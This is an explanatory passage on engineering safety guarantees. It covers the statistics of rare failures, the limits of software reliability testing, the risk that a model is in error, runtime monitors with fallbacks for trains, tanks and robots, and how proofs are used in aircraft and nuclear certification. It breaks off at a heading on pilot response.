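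A 0.13% chance per stop of violating the assumption can also lead to different outcomes over many stops. If the braking rate varies independently from stop to stop, a train that makes 1,000 stops has a 74% chance of at least one violation. If the variation is between trains instead, one train in 740 violates the assumption at every stop and the others never do. In the second case, the railway can fix the problem by finding the bad train.

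### Over-approximation and its price

When engineers can't justify a probability, they can make the theorem cover a set of possibilities. An *over-approximation* is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more. A model in which the braking rate may change at any moment, but never drops below 0.7, over-approximates every train that brakes at least that well. If the theorem holds for every behaviour the model allows, it holds for those trains, and engineers don't need to know how likely each behaviour is.

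The same method works for people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with proofs of safety, suggests describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for each one, so that nobody has to predict which one the person will choose.

The worst case in a set can be hard to find. Mendizábal Sanz notes that setting every input to its most pessimistic value doesn't always produce the worst result. For example, drizzle can leave rails more slippery than heavy rain, which washes them clean, so an analyst who checks only dry weather and the heaviest possible rain would miss the worst case.

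The main drawback is that a set wide enough to be safe may be too wide for a useful guarantee. If engineers allow for braking rates down to 0.1 m/s², they must allow 8,000 metres for the train to stop from 40 m/s. The theorem is correct, but few railways could run a normal service with gaps that long between trains.

When a system includes people, there may be no useful theorem to prove. A car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 10 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the side of its path. If the model allows pedestrians to run at 3 m/s in any direction, this one can be in front of the car within half a second, and the car can't stop in time. In this model, no controller can be safe at that speed on a street with a pavement. Engineers can assume that pedestrians don't suddenly run into the road, but then the guarantee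 depends on an assumption that is sometimes false.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, consider this a general obstacle for machines that work in complicated surroundings. A model that covers every rare case, they argue, yields a risk bound too large to mean much. They propose to prove safety for those situations where a proof is feasible and to estimate the risk in the rest by sampling. Their upper bound on the remaining risk is a sum of four terms:

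failure rate in the simulated sample + sampling error + error in the model of the machine + error in the model of its surroundings.

If the sum is below the acceptable risk, the guarantee holds. More simulation reduces only the sampling error. The last two terms account for uncertainty about the models, and He et al. acknowledge that both are hard to calculate.

### What tests without a failure can show

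Engineers can also test an assumption directly. Suppose a train makes n test stops, and its braking rate never falls below 0.7. If the true probability of a violation is p and the stops are independent, a run of n stops without one has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 stops without a violation, the upper bound on p is 1%. If p were any larger, 300 stops in a row without a violation would happen less than 5% of the time. The engineers would need about 2,200 violation-free stops to support the figure of 0.13% without assuming a bell curve.

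Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver's help. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. By the same formula, the confidence in that conclusion is only about 63%, and reaching 95% would take three million such miles. They add that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same. It could fail, for instance, if other drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them.

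Nuclear engineers use nearly the same calculation for simulations. When a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the metal cladding around the fuel heats up. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives one of the safety criteria for the cladding, which must stay at or below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95%. Analysts choose each uncertain input at random from its distribution, run the simulation, and repeat.

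They need only 59 runs, using a method that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941 for quality control in factories. Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. A single run stays below T with probability 0.95, and all 59 do so with probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%. So with about 95% confidence, the hottest of the 59 runs reaches at least T. With 58 runs, the confidence would be just under 95%. If the hottest run stays below 1,200 °C, the simulation meets the criterion. The required number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the results' distribution, as long as the analysts draw the runs independently.

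The hottest of 59 runs is usually well above the temperature analysts want to know. For a bell curve, that temperature lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) got 2.313 standard deviations from the 59-run method, about 41% too far above the average. Analysts can get a less exaggerated figure by making 93 runs and using the second-highest result.

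Wilks's method accounts for uncertain inputs, but all 59 runs use the same equations. If the equations leave out a source of heat, every run does too. Mendizábal Sanz explains that American rules let analysts use probability distributions for many inputs, but require them to examine the whole plausible range of sizes for the broken pipe.

### Why testing can't reach one failure in a billion hours

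Aviation authorities expect some failures to be extremely rare, and the usual figure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby explains this figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic ways to fail, a rate of 10⁻⁹ for each adds up to about one catastrophe in the life of the fleet.

Testers would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure to support such a rate at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a stricter case, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take about 114,000 years on average with ten copies of the system running day and night, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

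They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input dropped from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The calculation is less discouraging for systems that rarely have to act. If a program receives one input a day and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed up its test this way. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

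Redundancy doesn't solve the testing problem. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would all fail together once in a billion uses if their failures were independent. But experiments have shown that programs written by separate teams often fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Testers would therefore have to measure how often the programs fail together, which would again take an impossible number of tests.

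### The probability that software is perfect

About a decade before Rushby's paper, Bev Littlewood suggested that assessors of critical software could estimate the probability that it never fails, rather than how often it fails. Software is *perfect* in this sense if it never has a critical failure, however long it runs. This requires more than correctness, because a program can correctly implement the wrong requirements.

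For one randomly chosen use of the software,

P(failure) = P(failure | perfect) P(perfect) + P(failure | imperfect) P(imperfect).

The vertical bar means "given that". Perfect software doesn't fail, so the first product is zero. If assessors make the worst-case assumption that imperfect software always fails, the second product is P(imperfect). The probability of failure is therefore at most the probability of imperfection.

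This bound doesn't grow with use. If software has a 10⁻⁴ probability of failing on each use, independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 uses without failing. If it instead has a 10⁻⁴ probability of being imperfect, it has at least a 99.99% chance of never failing.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) applied the idea to systems with a backup. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and its accepted failure probability is one in 1,000 demands. The backup is much simpler and uses no software, so someone could plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

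Two ordinary systems may fail on the same difficult demand, so multiplying their failure probabilities is a mistake. But the backup's design is either perfect or not, whichever demand arrives. If assessors know the two probabilities, a failure of the main system tells them nothing more about whether the backup is perfect, and they may multiply. One exception remains, which is a fault that affects both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for this:

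P(failure) ≤ C + P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

With their cautious figures, this is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better analysis reduced the backup's probability of imperfection from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, the total would fall only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because C would account for nearly all of it.

A proof can lower the probability of imperfection because it covers every demand at once, but it can't reduce that probability to zero. Rushby worries most that someone has written the requirements or assumptions incorrectly in formal language, less that the analysis has left something out, and least that the proof tool has accepted a false proof. For a system with a backup, he thinks enough care can reduce the probability of each of the first two errors to about 10⁻⁴, and of the third to about 10⁻⁵.

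Rushby bases the ranking on personal experience, and it is better supported than the figures. Fonseca and colleagues found three specification bugs in three verified research systems, a far higher rate than one in 10,000. Those systems were complicated prototypes, whereas Rushby is considering small, simple safety monitors, so the comparison doesn't refute him. But it does show how much the simplicity and the extra checking have to achieve. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, and that "we really have little idea what values might be assessed in practice".

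### When the argument itself may be wrong

A proof that a model fails with some tiny probability doesn't cover the possibility that the model is inadequate. The full calculation is

P(failure) = P(failure | model adequate) P(model adequate) + P(failure | model inadequate) P(model inadequate).

Suppose engineers prove that, in their model, a train overruns with a probability of one in a billion per stop. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance of being inadequate, and the train would then overrun once in 1,000 stops, the total risk is just over one in a million per stop, about 1,000 times the proved risk. Lowering the proved risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

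*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses these figures for a scientific report on a possible catastrophe, and examines the safety arguments for particle colliders. One concern about a collider on Long Island was that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. But their argument took about 30 steps, and if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

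Five years after the collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The argument relied on the fact that the Earth and the stars have survived similar collisions in nature, but observers can exist only on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below 10⁻¹² per year. The argument was flawed but its conclusion still held, so P(failure | model inadequate) can be small.

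When an argument gives an event an extremely small probability, the total probability of the event depends almost entirely on the chance that the argument is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. We can't realistically be confident enough in any argument for the difference between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰ to affect the total.

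The true risk could be lower than the estimate as well as higher, but Ord and colleagues argue that an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. They add that even if their own argument has a 90% chance of being wrong, the best estimate in the example is about 10⁻⁷, 100 times the original figure.

A guarantee can be wrong for three reasons: the background theory is inadequate, the model based on it is inadequate, or the calculation contains a mistake. Machine-checked proofs mainly help with the calculation. Suppose a calculation error and an inadequate model each have a one in 1,000 chance of occurring. Checking the proof by machine could nearly eliminate the calculation error, but that would reduce the combined chance of error by only about half.

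A second, independent argument can reduce the remaining uncertainty. The safety report for the Geneva collider argues first that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate, and then, from the survival of dense stars, that even stable ones would grow too slowly to matter. Railways add a physical safeguard by keeping a stretch of track clear beyond many signals. If the braking model is wrong and a train passes the signal, it may still hit nothing.

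### An error probability for every step

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to include model error in a proof about a machine that acts in many steps. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a controller provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 10⁻⁴ and n = 10,000, the bound is about 37%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. To guarantee 99% over the same period, ε would have to be about one in a million. The true probability of success may be much higher than the bound, because a wrong step doesn't always lead to a violation.

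But the formula requires more than an average error rate. Consider three ways in which a model could be wrong with a probability of 10⁻⁴ at each step:

- If the errors are independent, 37% of runs have none.
- If the model is either right throughout a run or wrong throughout, 99.99% of runs have none.
- If every run contains exactly one error, at a random step, no run is free of errors.

The third case violates the bound. An example is a railway line with one greasy spot that moves from day to day. The chance of meeting the spot at any given place is small, but a train that covers the whole line always meets it. For the bound to hold, the probability of an error at each step must be at most ε *given that the model has been right so far*. In the third case, this conditional probability rises during the run and reaches 100% at the last step.

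The value of ε must also apply to the situations the controller creates. If engineers measured the model's errors while cautious humans were driving, the model may be wrong much more often when a computer brakes late. Dalrymple and colleagues present the formula as a very simple example and don't explain how to find ε.

### Where a probability of model error could come from

The most direct evidence comes from a long series of tests on the real system. These tests count every failure, whether or not the model predicted it, so the result doesn't depend on knowing the cause. After 3,000 independent stops without an overrun, the probability of an overrun from any cause is below 1 in 1,000 per stop with 95% confidence, even if the model is poor. If the engineers claim 1 in a billion, the remaining factor of a million depends on their trust in the model. Rushby considers such testing feasible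 for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000.

The chance that an argument is wrong can also be estimated from how often similar arguments have failed. Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers. One study of a medical database found a raw rate of 0.0063%, but estimated that it would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. These figures differ by a factor of up to 160, and retractions only reflect serious errors that someone notices. For simple arithmetic, Ord and colleagues use the error rate for hospital drug doses, which is 1 to 2%. None of these figures is about braking models. A railway could get a more relevant rate by keeping records of its own past models, but it would need thousands of them to support an error rate of one in 1,000.

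Where records are lacking, assessors have to rely on judgement. Littlewood and Rushby describe a rule that helps keep their judgements consistent, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that the main system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the backup's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the product of the two probabilities is below 10⁻⁸. The combined claim is much stronger than either original claim, but the doubt about it is 15%, compared with 5% and 10% for the originals.

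Some doubts about a model are Knightian, so even careful judgement has little evidence to work from. Before the Spectre attack became public, for instance, most people who relied on proofs about processors had no basis for estimating the probability of such a leak. In such cases, engineers can work backwards from an acceptable risk to a limit on the chance that the model is inadequate. If a railway accepts one overrun in ten million stops, and an inadequate model would lead to one in 1,000, the chance that the model is inadequate can be at most one in 10,000. The engineers still have to judge whether their evidence supports that limit, but they don't need an exact probability.

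British assessors often decide in advance to reject any claim that a system's failure probability is below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They apply this limit however small the calculated figure is, because they expect some doubt about requirements and shared faults to remain.

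## Checking the model's assumptions during operation

Assessors decide how far to trust a model before the system goes into service. A *runtime monitor* is a component that keeps testing the model while the system operates. On a train, it uses speed and position readings to check whether the brakes work as the theorem assumes. It usually comes with a *fallback*, a simple action such as full braking that the system takes when the readings don't fit the model.

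### How a proof yields a monitor

Monitoring whether a train meets its specification would be useless, because the alarm would sound only after the train had passed m. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive an earlier warning from the model.

Their method starts with a model that someone has already verified. In their example, a controller regulates the flow f into or out of a tank with water level x and maximum level m. It chooses a new flow at least every ε seconds, and the model allows any flow with

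−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Between choices, the level changes at the rate f. The tank can't overflow in this model, because the inflow adds at most ε × (m − x)/ε = m − x before the controller chooses again.

The safety proof covers every run of the model. The monitor has to settle a different question, which is whether at least one run leads from the previous readings to the current ones. Mitsch and Platzer write this as a formula in which x is the previous level and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are the new level, the chosen flow and the time since the last choice. KeYmaera X then applies its rules as if to prove the formula. It can't finish, because the answer depends on readings that don't exist yet, but each rule removes a piece of the model. The endless repetition becomes a single round, the controller's choice becomes an inequality, and the solution of the differential equation replaces the equation. Only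 arithmetic remains:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

The monitor consists of these conditions. Each step in deriving them is a proof step, so whenever the conditions hold, the model has a run that matches the readings.

In each control cycle, the computer checks the conditions using the latest numbers. Suppose the tank holds at most 10 units, the level was 6, and the controller chose a flow of 0.5 units per second for two seconds. The model predicts a level of 7. If the sensor shows 7.1, the equation doesn't hold, perhaps because a valve doesn't close fully, and the computer switches to the fallback, which drains the tank. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes this kind of check as finishing the proof at run time.

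A check on the water level can detect a deviation only after it has happened, but the computer can test a command before it reaches the valves and replace it if it is unsafe. Mitsch and Platzer derive a separate condition for this test from the controller's part of the model, so the controller itself can be unverified software. They also derive a *prediction monitor*, which allows a command only if the system would stay safe until the next cycle even if its motion deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

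They demonstrated two of these checks in a simulation with a two-second cycle. At 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow, and the check on commands rejected it. At 12 seconds an unexplained extra inflow of 0.05 began. The commands were still correct, so that check found nothing. The comparison of water levels detected a mismatch at 14 seconds, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing. Platzer points out that an older design called Simplex, which switches from an experimental controller to a trusted one, checks only whether the control is safe.

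The conditions are short, with 78 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations in the checks on commands for models of cruise control, speed limits and a ground robot. KeYmaera X derived each of these checks in under half a minute.

### What a satisfied monitor guarantees

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive readings has passed the check, the system meets its specification at the latest reading. This follows because each pair corresponds to a piece of a run of the model, the pieces join into one complete run, and the original theorem covers all runs. The result applies to the past and present, and the prediction monitor extends it to the next cycle.

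Several assumptions remain:

- The sensors report the true values, or stay within a stated error.
- The computer completes a check at least every ε seconds and runs the monitor's code correctly.
- Until the next check, the real machine deviates from the model by no more than a stated amount.
- The fallback has the effect that the model predicts.

More proofs can address part of the second assumption. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program the processor executes. It left only the behaviour of the physical surroundings unproved, and the monitors check that.

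The third assumption is necessary because a machine that could deviate from its model by any amount between two checks could do anything in that time. Mitsch and Platzer accept that no guarantee is possible without this assumption. The fallback would still start as early as possible, but only as a best effort.

### When the brakes turn out to be weak

For a braking train with b = 1 m/s², the corresponding check is that the speed falls by at least 1 m/s every second. Suppose the train is moving at 40 m/s, 800 metres from m, when the computer applies the brakes. They deliver only 0.5 m/s², so the train needs 1,600 metres to stop. After one second the speed is 39.5 m/s instead of 39, so the check fails and the monitor detects the fault. But the train has only 760 metres left and needs 1,560. If nothing else slows it down, it passes m at 28 m/s, or about 100 km/h.

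A second braking system could still save it. The table shows the total deceleration the train would need from the moment of detection.

| Time until detection | Speed | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 39.5 m/s | 760 m | 1.03 m/s² |
| 4 seconds | 38 m/s | 644 m | 1.12 m/s² |
| 10 seconds | 35 m/s | 425 m | 1.44 m/s² |
| 20 seconds | 30 m/s | 100 m | 4.5 m/s² |

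Detecting a false assumption helps only while a safe action is still possible. After 20 seconds, the monitor's result about the brakes would be just as accurate, but the train would need to brake at 4.5 m/s², which no ordinary train can do.

A prediction monitor would have required a margin in advance. If the railway allows for one second of braking at 0.5 m/s², the computer must start braking 820 metres before m instead of 800. After the weak second, the train has just over 780 metres left, which is enough to stop at 1 m/s². The extra 20 metres cover a brief deviation, provided that the fallback then brakes at the full rate. A fallback that uses the same brakes, or others that press on the same greasy wheels, depends on the assumption that has just failed. To cover brakes that stay weak, the railway must either start braking 1,600 metres before m or fit a fallback that works differently,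 such as magnets that grip the rail.

The computer could also check the brakes earlier, for example by applying them for five seconds when the train is still 3,000 metres from m. If the train slows at only 0.5 m/s², its speed falls by 2.5 m/s, and the computer detects the problem with 2,806 metres left, when the train needs 1,406 metres to stop. However, the test measures braking only on that stretch of track, and the rails may be more slippery near the signal.

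Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove when a fallback restores safety. It does so after a bad command because the computer can discard the command before it takes effect. When the physical system deviates from the model, their theorem requires the fallback to begin where the deviation begins. Sensor readings reveal the deviation only afterwards, so in practice a safety margin has to cover the delay.

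Even a fallback that works may not be safe. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a nuclear-inspection robot with a formally verified function that stops it when it gets too close to an obstacle. The paper acknowledges that stopping doesn't help if the robot stops in a hazardous place. An aircraft in flight can't stop. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for automated driving, checks each planned manoeuvre before the car carries it out and brakes if none passes. The braking doesn't have to pass the same check, so the car has the least assurance when every other option has failed.

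### What the readings can't show

The train example assumed a perfect speedometer. If each reading can be off by 1 m/s in either direction, two readings can be wrong in opposite directions, so a mismatch of up to 2 m/s with the model may be measurement error. The weak brakes add 0.5 m/s of mismatch every second, so the monitor may need a little over four seconds to detect them. By then the train needs a deceleration of 1.12 m/s² instead of 1.03.

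Mitsch and Platzer show that a monitor can do much worse if it compares each reading only with the previous one, because the true value can then drift a little in every cycle without triggering an alarm. With an error limit of Δ, the drift over n cycles can reach 2Δ(n + 1). For the speedometer in the example, that is 22 m/s over ten cycles. The remedy is to keep a running estimate of where the true value can lie and narrow it with each reading.

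Some quantities can't be measured directly. A car's computer, for example, can measure changes in speed but not how much the wheels slip. The monitor therefore checks whether any amount of slip within the allowed range would explain the readings. If one would, it raises no alarm, even if the real cause is different. The controller must therefore choose commands that are safe for every amount of slip consistent with the readings.

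These results assume that sensors stay within their stated error, and a faulty sensor can make a false assumption look true. If a train's wheel locks and slides, a sensor that counts its rotations reports a speed near zero, so the monitor would register excellent braking while the train slid past the signal. Wheel sensors were misleading in a similar way at Warsaw, where the aircraft's tyres slid on a film of water. The warehouse robot that needs 0.95 metres to stop can fail in a comparable way. If a pallet blocks its view, it can detect only 0.8 metres of clear floor, but if an outdated map shows enough room to stop, any check that uses the map will approve the movement.

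A stricter check can reduce missed alarms, but it produces false alarms. The tank's condition x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ is an exact equation, so real sensor readings would almost never satisfy it. Mitsch and Platzer therefore build the expected measurement errors and disturbances into the model before they derive the monitor. The proof then has to cover a wider range of behaviour, which has the usual drawback of over-approximation. Even rare false alarms add up. If a train's computer checks once a second and one check in 10,000 fails without cause, the train makes an unnecessary emergency stop about every three hours.

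### Combining several monitors

A guarantee usually rests on several assumptions, and a monitor often can't determine with certainty whether one of them holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) have each monitor output a probability that its assumption holds, then combine these probabilities. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions. Then they calibrate each monitor on recorded runs, so that when it outputs 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. If safety requires both of two assumptions, the simplest way to combine their probabilities is to multiply them.

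Multiplying the probabilities of the assumptions gives the exact probability that all of them hold if they are independent. If two assumptions each hold with a probability of 90%, the product is 81%. The true probability that both hold is 90% if they always fail together and 80% if they never do, so multiplication overstates safety by at most one percentage point. The error can be much larger for redundant sensors, because safety requires only one of them to work. If two sensors each work with a probability of 90%, assuming independence gives a 99% probability that at least one works. But if fog always blinds both at once, the true figure is 90%, and the risk is ten times as high as calculated.

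Multiplying two monitors' probabilities can overstate the probability that both assumptions hold, even if each monitor is calibrated. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on this overstatement, which is 25 percentage points for two perfectly calibrated monitors.

The method was tested on two simulated machines steered by neural networks, a car in 2,002 runs and an underwater vehicle in 194. The car has a weak engine and must climb a hill within 110 time steps, which it can do only by first gaining speed on the opposite slope. The first assumption concerns the car's starting position and sensor errors, and the second is that the hill is the less steep of two possible hills. The underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. In a third of its runs a fin could jam, which would violate the assumption about how the vehicle turns.

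A good monitor should report higher confidence before a safe outcome than before an unsafe one. Given one randomly chosen moment of each kind, the car's two monitors ranked them correctly 70% and 67% of the time, and the product of their confidences did so 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the underwater vehicle, the figures were 80%, 66% and 82%. Combining the monitors therefore helped, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle, and about one pair in five was still in the wrong order.

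In its worst range, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points for both machines. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle, but the average error rose from 11 to 31 points because the monitors' confidence was now far too low. For the car, recalibration hardly changed the overstatement, because one monitor had become less reliable when its confidence was highest. They suggest using such confidence as an early warning rather than as "a final arbiter of safety".

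An alarm is also informative only if breaking the assumption usually leads to harm. It usually did here, since with an assumption violated, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%. A train with generous margins would still stop safely after most violations of its braking assumption, so its monitor would raise many alarms before safe stops.

### Tests on robots and driving software

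In 2018, Bohrer and colleagues ran their verified controller and monitors on an ordinary commercial robot. Recent studies use more complicated software, but mostly with simulated vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies the approach to Autoware, open-source self-driving software that companies also use on real roads. The study covers the part that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands, by default every 0.03 seconds.

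That part is too complicated to verify directly in KeYmaera X, so Ishii adapted an existing model of a ground robot, in which the robot may choose any curve and any acceleration that meet certain conditions. One condition is that the next target point lies within a distance ε of the arc the car is steering along. Ishii proved that a car that meets the conditions stays close to its planned path and can reach the target to within the stated accuracy.

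Ishii tested whether Autoware meets the conditions by adding code to record the relevant signals, having the software drive from a standstill to a stop on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district in two simulators, and checking the recordings. The car came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target positions and 0.8 m/s of its target speeds. Because the same program would run in a real car, this is good evidence about the software, but it is no evidence about real tyres or sensors. The check took place after the drive, so it couldn't have triggered a fallback.

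*Safe-ROS* tested its stop function in simulation and in the laboratory against a single requirement, to stop near obstacles. The paper accordingly limits its guarantee mainly to the function's internal decisions, not the whole robot in operation. Neither study shows how often a monitor on a real vehicle would miss a violation or stop the vehicle needlessly, which is what an operator would most want to know.

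### Whether a real guarantee would need a monitor

A train that has been proved safe still needs a monitor to watch for danger, because the proof depends on assumptions about the train and its surroundings. In the inference that Li and colleagues set out, the proof establishes only the model guarantee. The monitor tests the other premise, that these assumptions hold.

The objection is partly right. If its assumptions are true, a theorem guarantees before departure, even without a monitor, that the train will stop at every signal. A monitor ensures that the computer will react if the readings contradict the assumptions, but not that the assumptions will stay true. Where the worst case is well known and easy to allow for, as with a slow train on a quiet line, engineers may do better to prove safety for the worst case and keep the monitor as a precaution.

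A monitor also replaces one set of assumptions with another. The railway no longer has to assume that the main brakes always deliver 1 m/s², but it has to assume that the speedometer is accurate to 1 m/s and that the reserve brake works. The exchange is worthwhile if the new assumptions are easier to check. A workshop can test the speedometer and reserve brake before every journey, but not the rails at every signal.

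Monitors also produce evidence that engineers lack when they first choose their assumptions. Mitsch suggests using the monitors' records to check how well a model fits, whether a simulator resembles the real surroundings, and whether a machine is wearing out. A long series of stops without an alarm lets engineers estimate an upper limit on how often the braking assumption fails, but only for failures the monitor can detect. It would miss, for example, a sliding wheel that looks like good braking.

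## How safety-critical industries examine models and assumptions

Before an airliner or a reactor goes into service, a regulator has to accept the maker's evidence, so the maker can't decide alone that its assumptions are good enough. When part of that evidence is a proof, the regulator needs rules about what other evidence to require.

### Proofs in aircraft software

Most software in civil aircraft follows DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA. Developers turn system requirements into software requirements, then into a design, source code and an executable program, and show that each complies with the one before. The standard requires more evidence when a software failure would be more dangerous. In the 1992 edition, DO-178B, Rushby counts 28 objectives for Level D, the lowest level with any, and 66 for Level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic.

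Under DO-178B, tests were the normal evidence that the executable program met its requirements. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), usually known as DO-333, allows proofs to replace some of them. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described a draft in 2010 that set three conditions:

- The notation has a precise mathematical meaning.
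- The method is *sound*, which means that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
- The applicant describes and justifies every assumption of each analysis, such as those about the computer or the range of the data.

A sound tool for calculating how much memory a program needs may overestimate the amount, but it must not underestimate it. A tool that searches only the most likely cases can be good at finding bugs, but it isn't sound, so finding no bugs with it doesn't count as a proof. The third condition applies, for example, when a proof that a calculation never overflows depends on the speed sensor reporting at most 100 m/s. The applicant then has to explain why the sensor can't report more.

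Airbus began replacing tests with proofs, with the authorities' agreement, before the supplement existed. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the "unit proof" that Airbus used for parts of the critical software on the A400M, A380 and A350. An engineer writes a formal specification for a small piece of C code, the code is produced in another step, and a prover checks that the code meets the specification. One such prover, Frama-C, assumes that the code never uses an invalid memory address and that its arithmetic never overflows. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), a second tool, Astrée, proves both assumptions by analysing the whole program, which is about as strong a justification as they could have.

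Few assumptions about hardware can get that treatment, which is one reason testing continues. Airbus still tests how the pieces work together, how long they take and how they behave on the real computer. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to stay the main evidence about the executable program. An applicant who proves something about the source code also has to show that the compiler preserved it. Rushby says that tests also probe the assumptions behind a proof, and that a failure in final testing should cast doubt on the whole argument for the system, not just on the line of code at fault. For SPIDER, a fault-tolerant computer, NASA used a proof to guarantee recovery from ordinary faults and laboratory tests to check the proof's assumptions.

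If no test derived from the requirements runs a certain part of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. A proof covers every case of a requirement but can't reveal that another requirement is missing. DO-333 therefore replaces the test-coverage check with four others. Developers confirm that they have proved every requirement and verified every assumption, that the requirements state an output for every input condition, that no output depends on an input it shouldn't, and that no code lacks a requirement. People do the last check, and part of the second, by review. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods can't, in general, detect missing requirements.

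They report that proof was cheaper than unit testing at Airbus, mainly because engineers can rerun it after each change, though several of them work for the companies concerned. Adoption elsewhere was slow. Moy (2017) wrote in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* that no certification project had yet acknowledged using the supplement, which he attributed to a lack of agreement about how to apply it. Some manufacturers use the same tools more cautiously. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Rolls-Royce and Collins Aerospace use model checkers to generate test cases, so the evidence they submit is still a set of tests.

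Moy and Ledinot also note that software built under DO-178B had never caused a death by failing to implement its requirements. That is a remarkable record for two decades of flying, but it is little evidence that the requirements were right. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) points out that DO-178B covers verification, not validation, and takes safety requirements as an input from a separate process. Assumptions about what a pilot will do belong to that separate process.

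### Protection software in a nuclear power station

British nuclear regulators require the supplier of reactor shutdown software to show that it developed the software well, and they require people independent of the supplier to examine the finished product. At Sizewell B, whose two shutdown systems appear in Littlewood and Rushby's calculation, separate teams analysed the main system's source code mathematically and compared the machine code in its memory chips with the source. Because of this comparison, nobody had to assume the compiler was correct.

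Reactor software can also undergo statistical testing, because it rarely has to act. Testers simulate emergencies and count the failures. Rushby stresses that this works only if each kind of emergency is as common in the tests as in real operation. If nine real emergencies in ten begin with a slow leak and the tests consist mostly of sudden pipe breaks, the results don't show how often the software would fail in real operation. Testers also need to know the right response to each simulated emergency. If they take it from the same requirements the programmers used, the tests won't catch a mistake in those requirements.

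### How quickly a pilot responds

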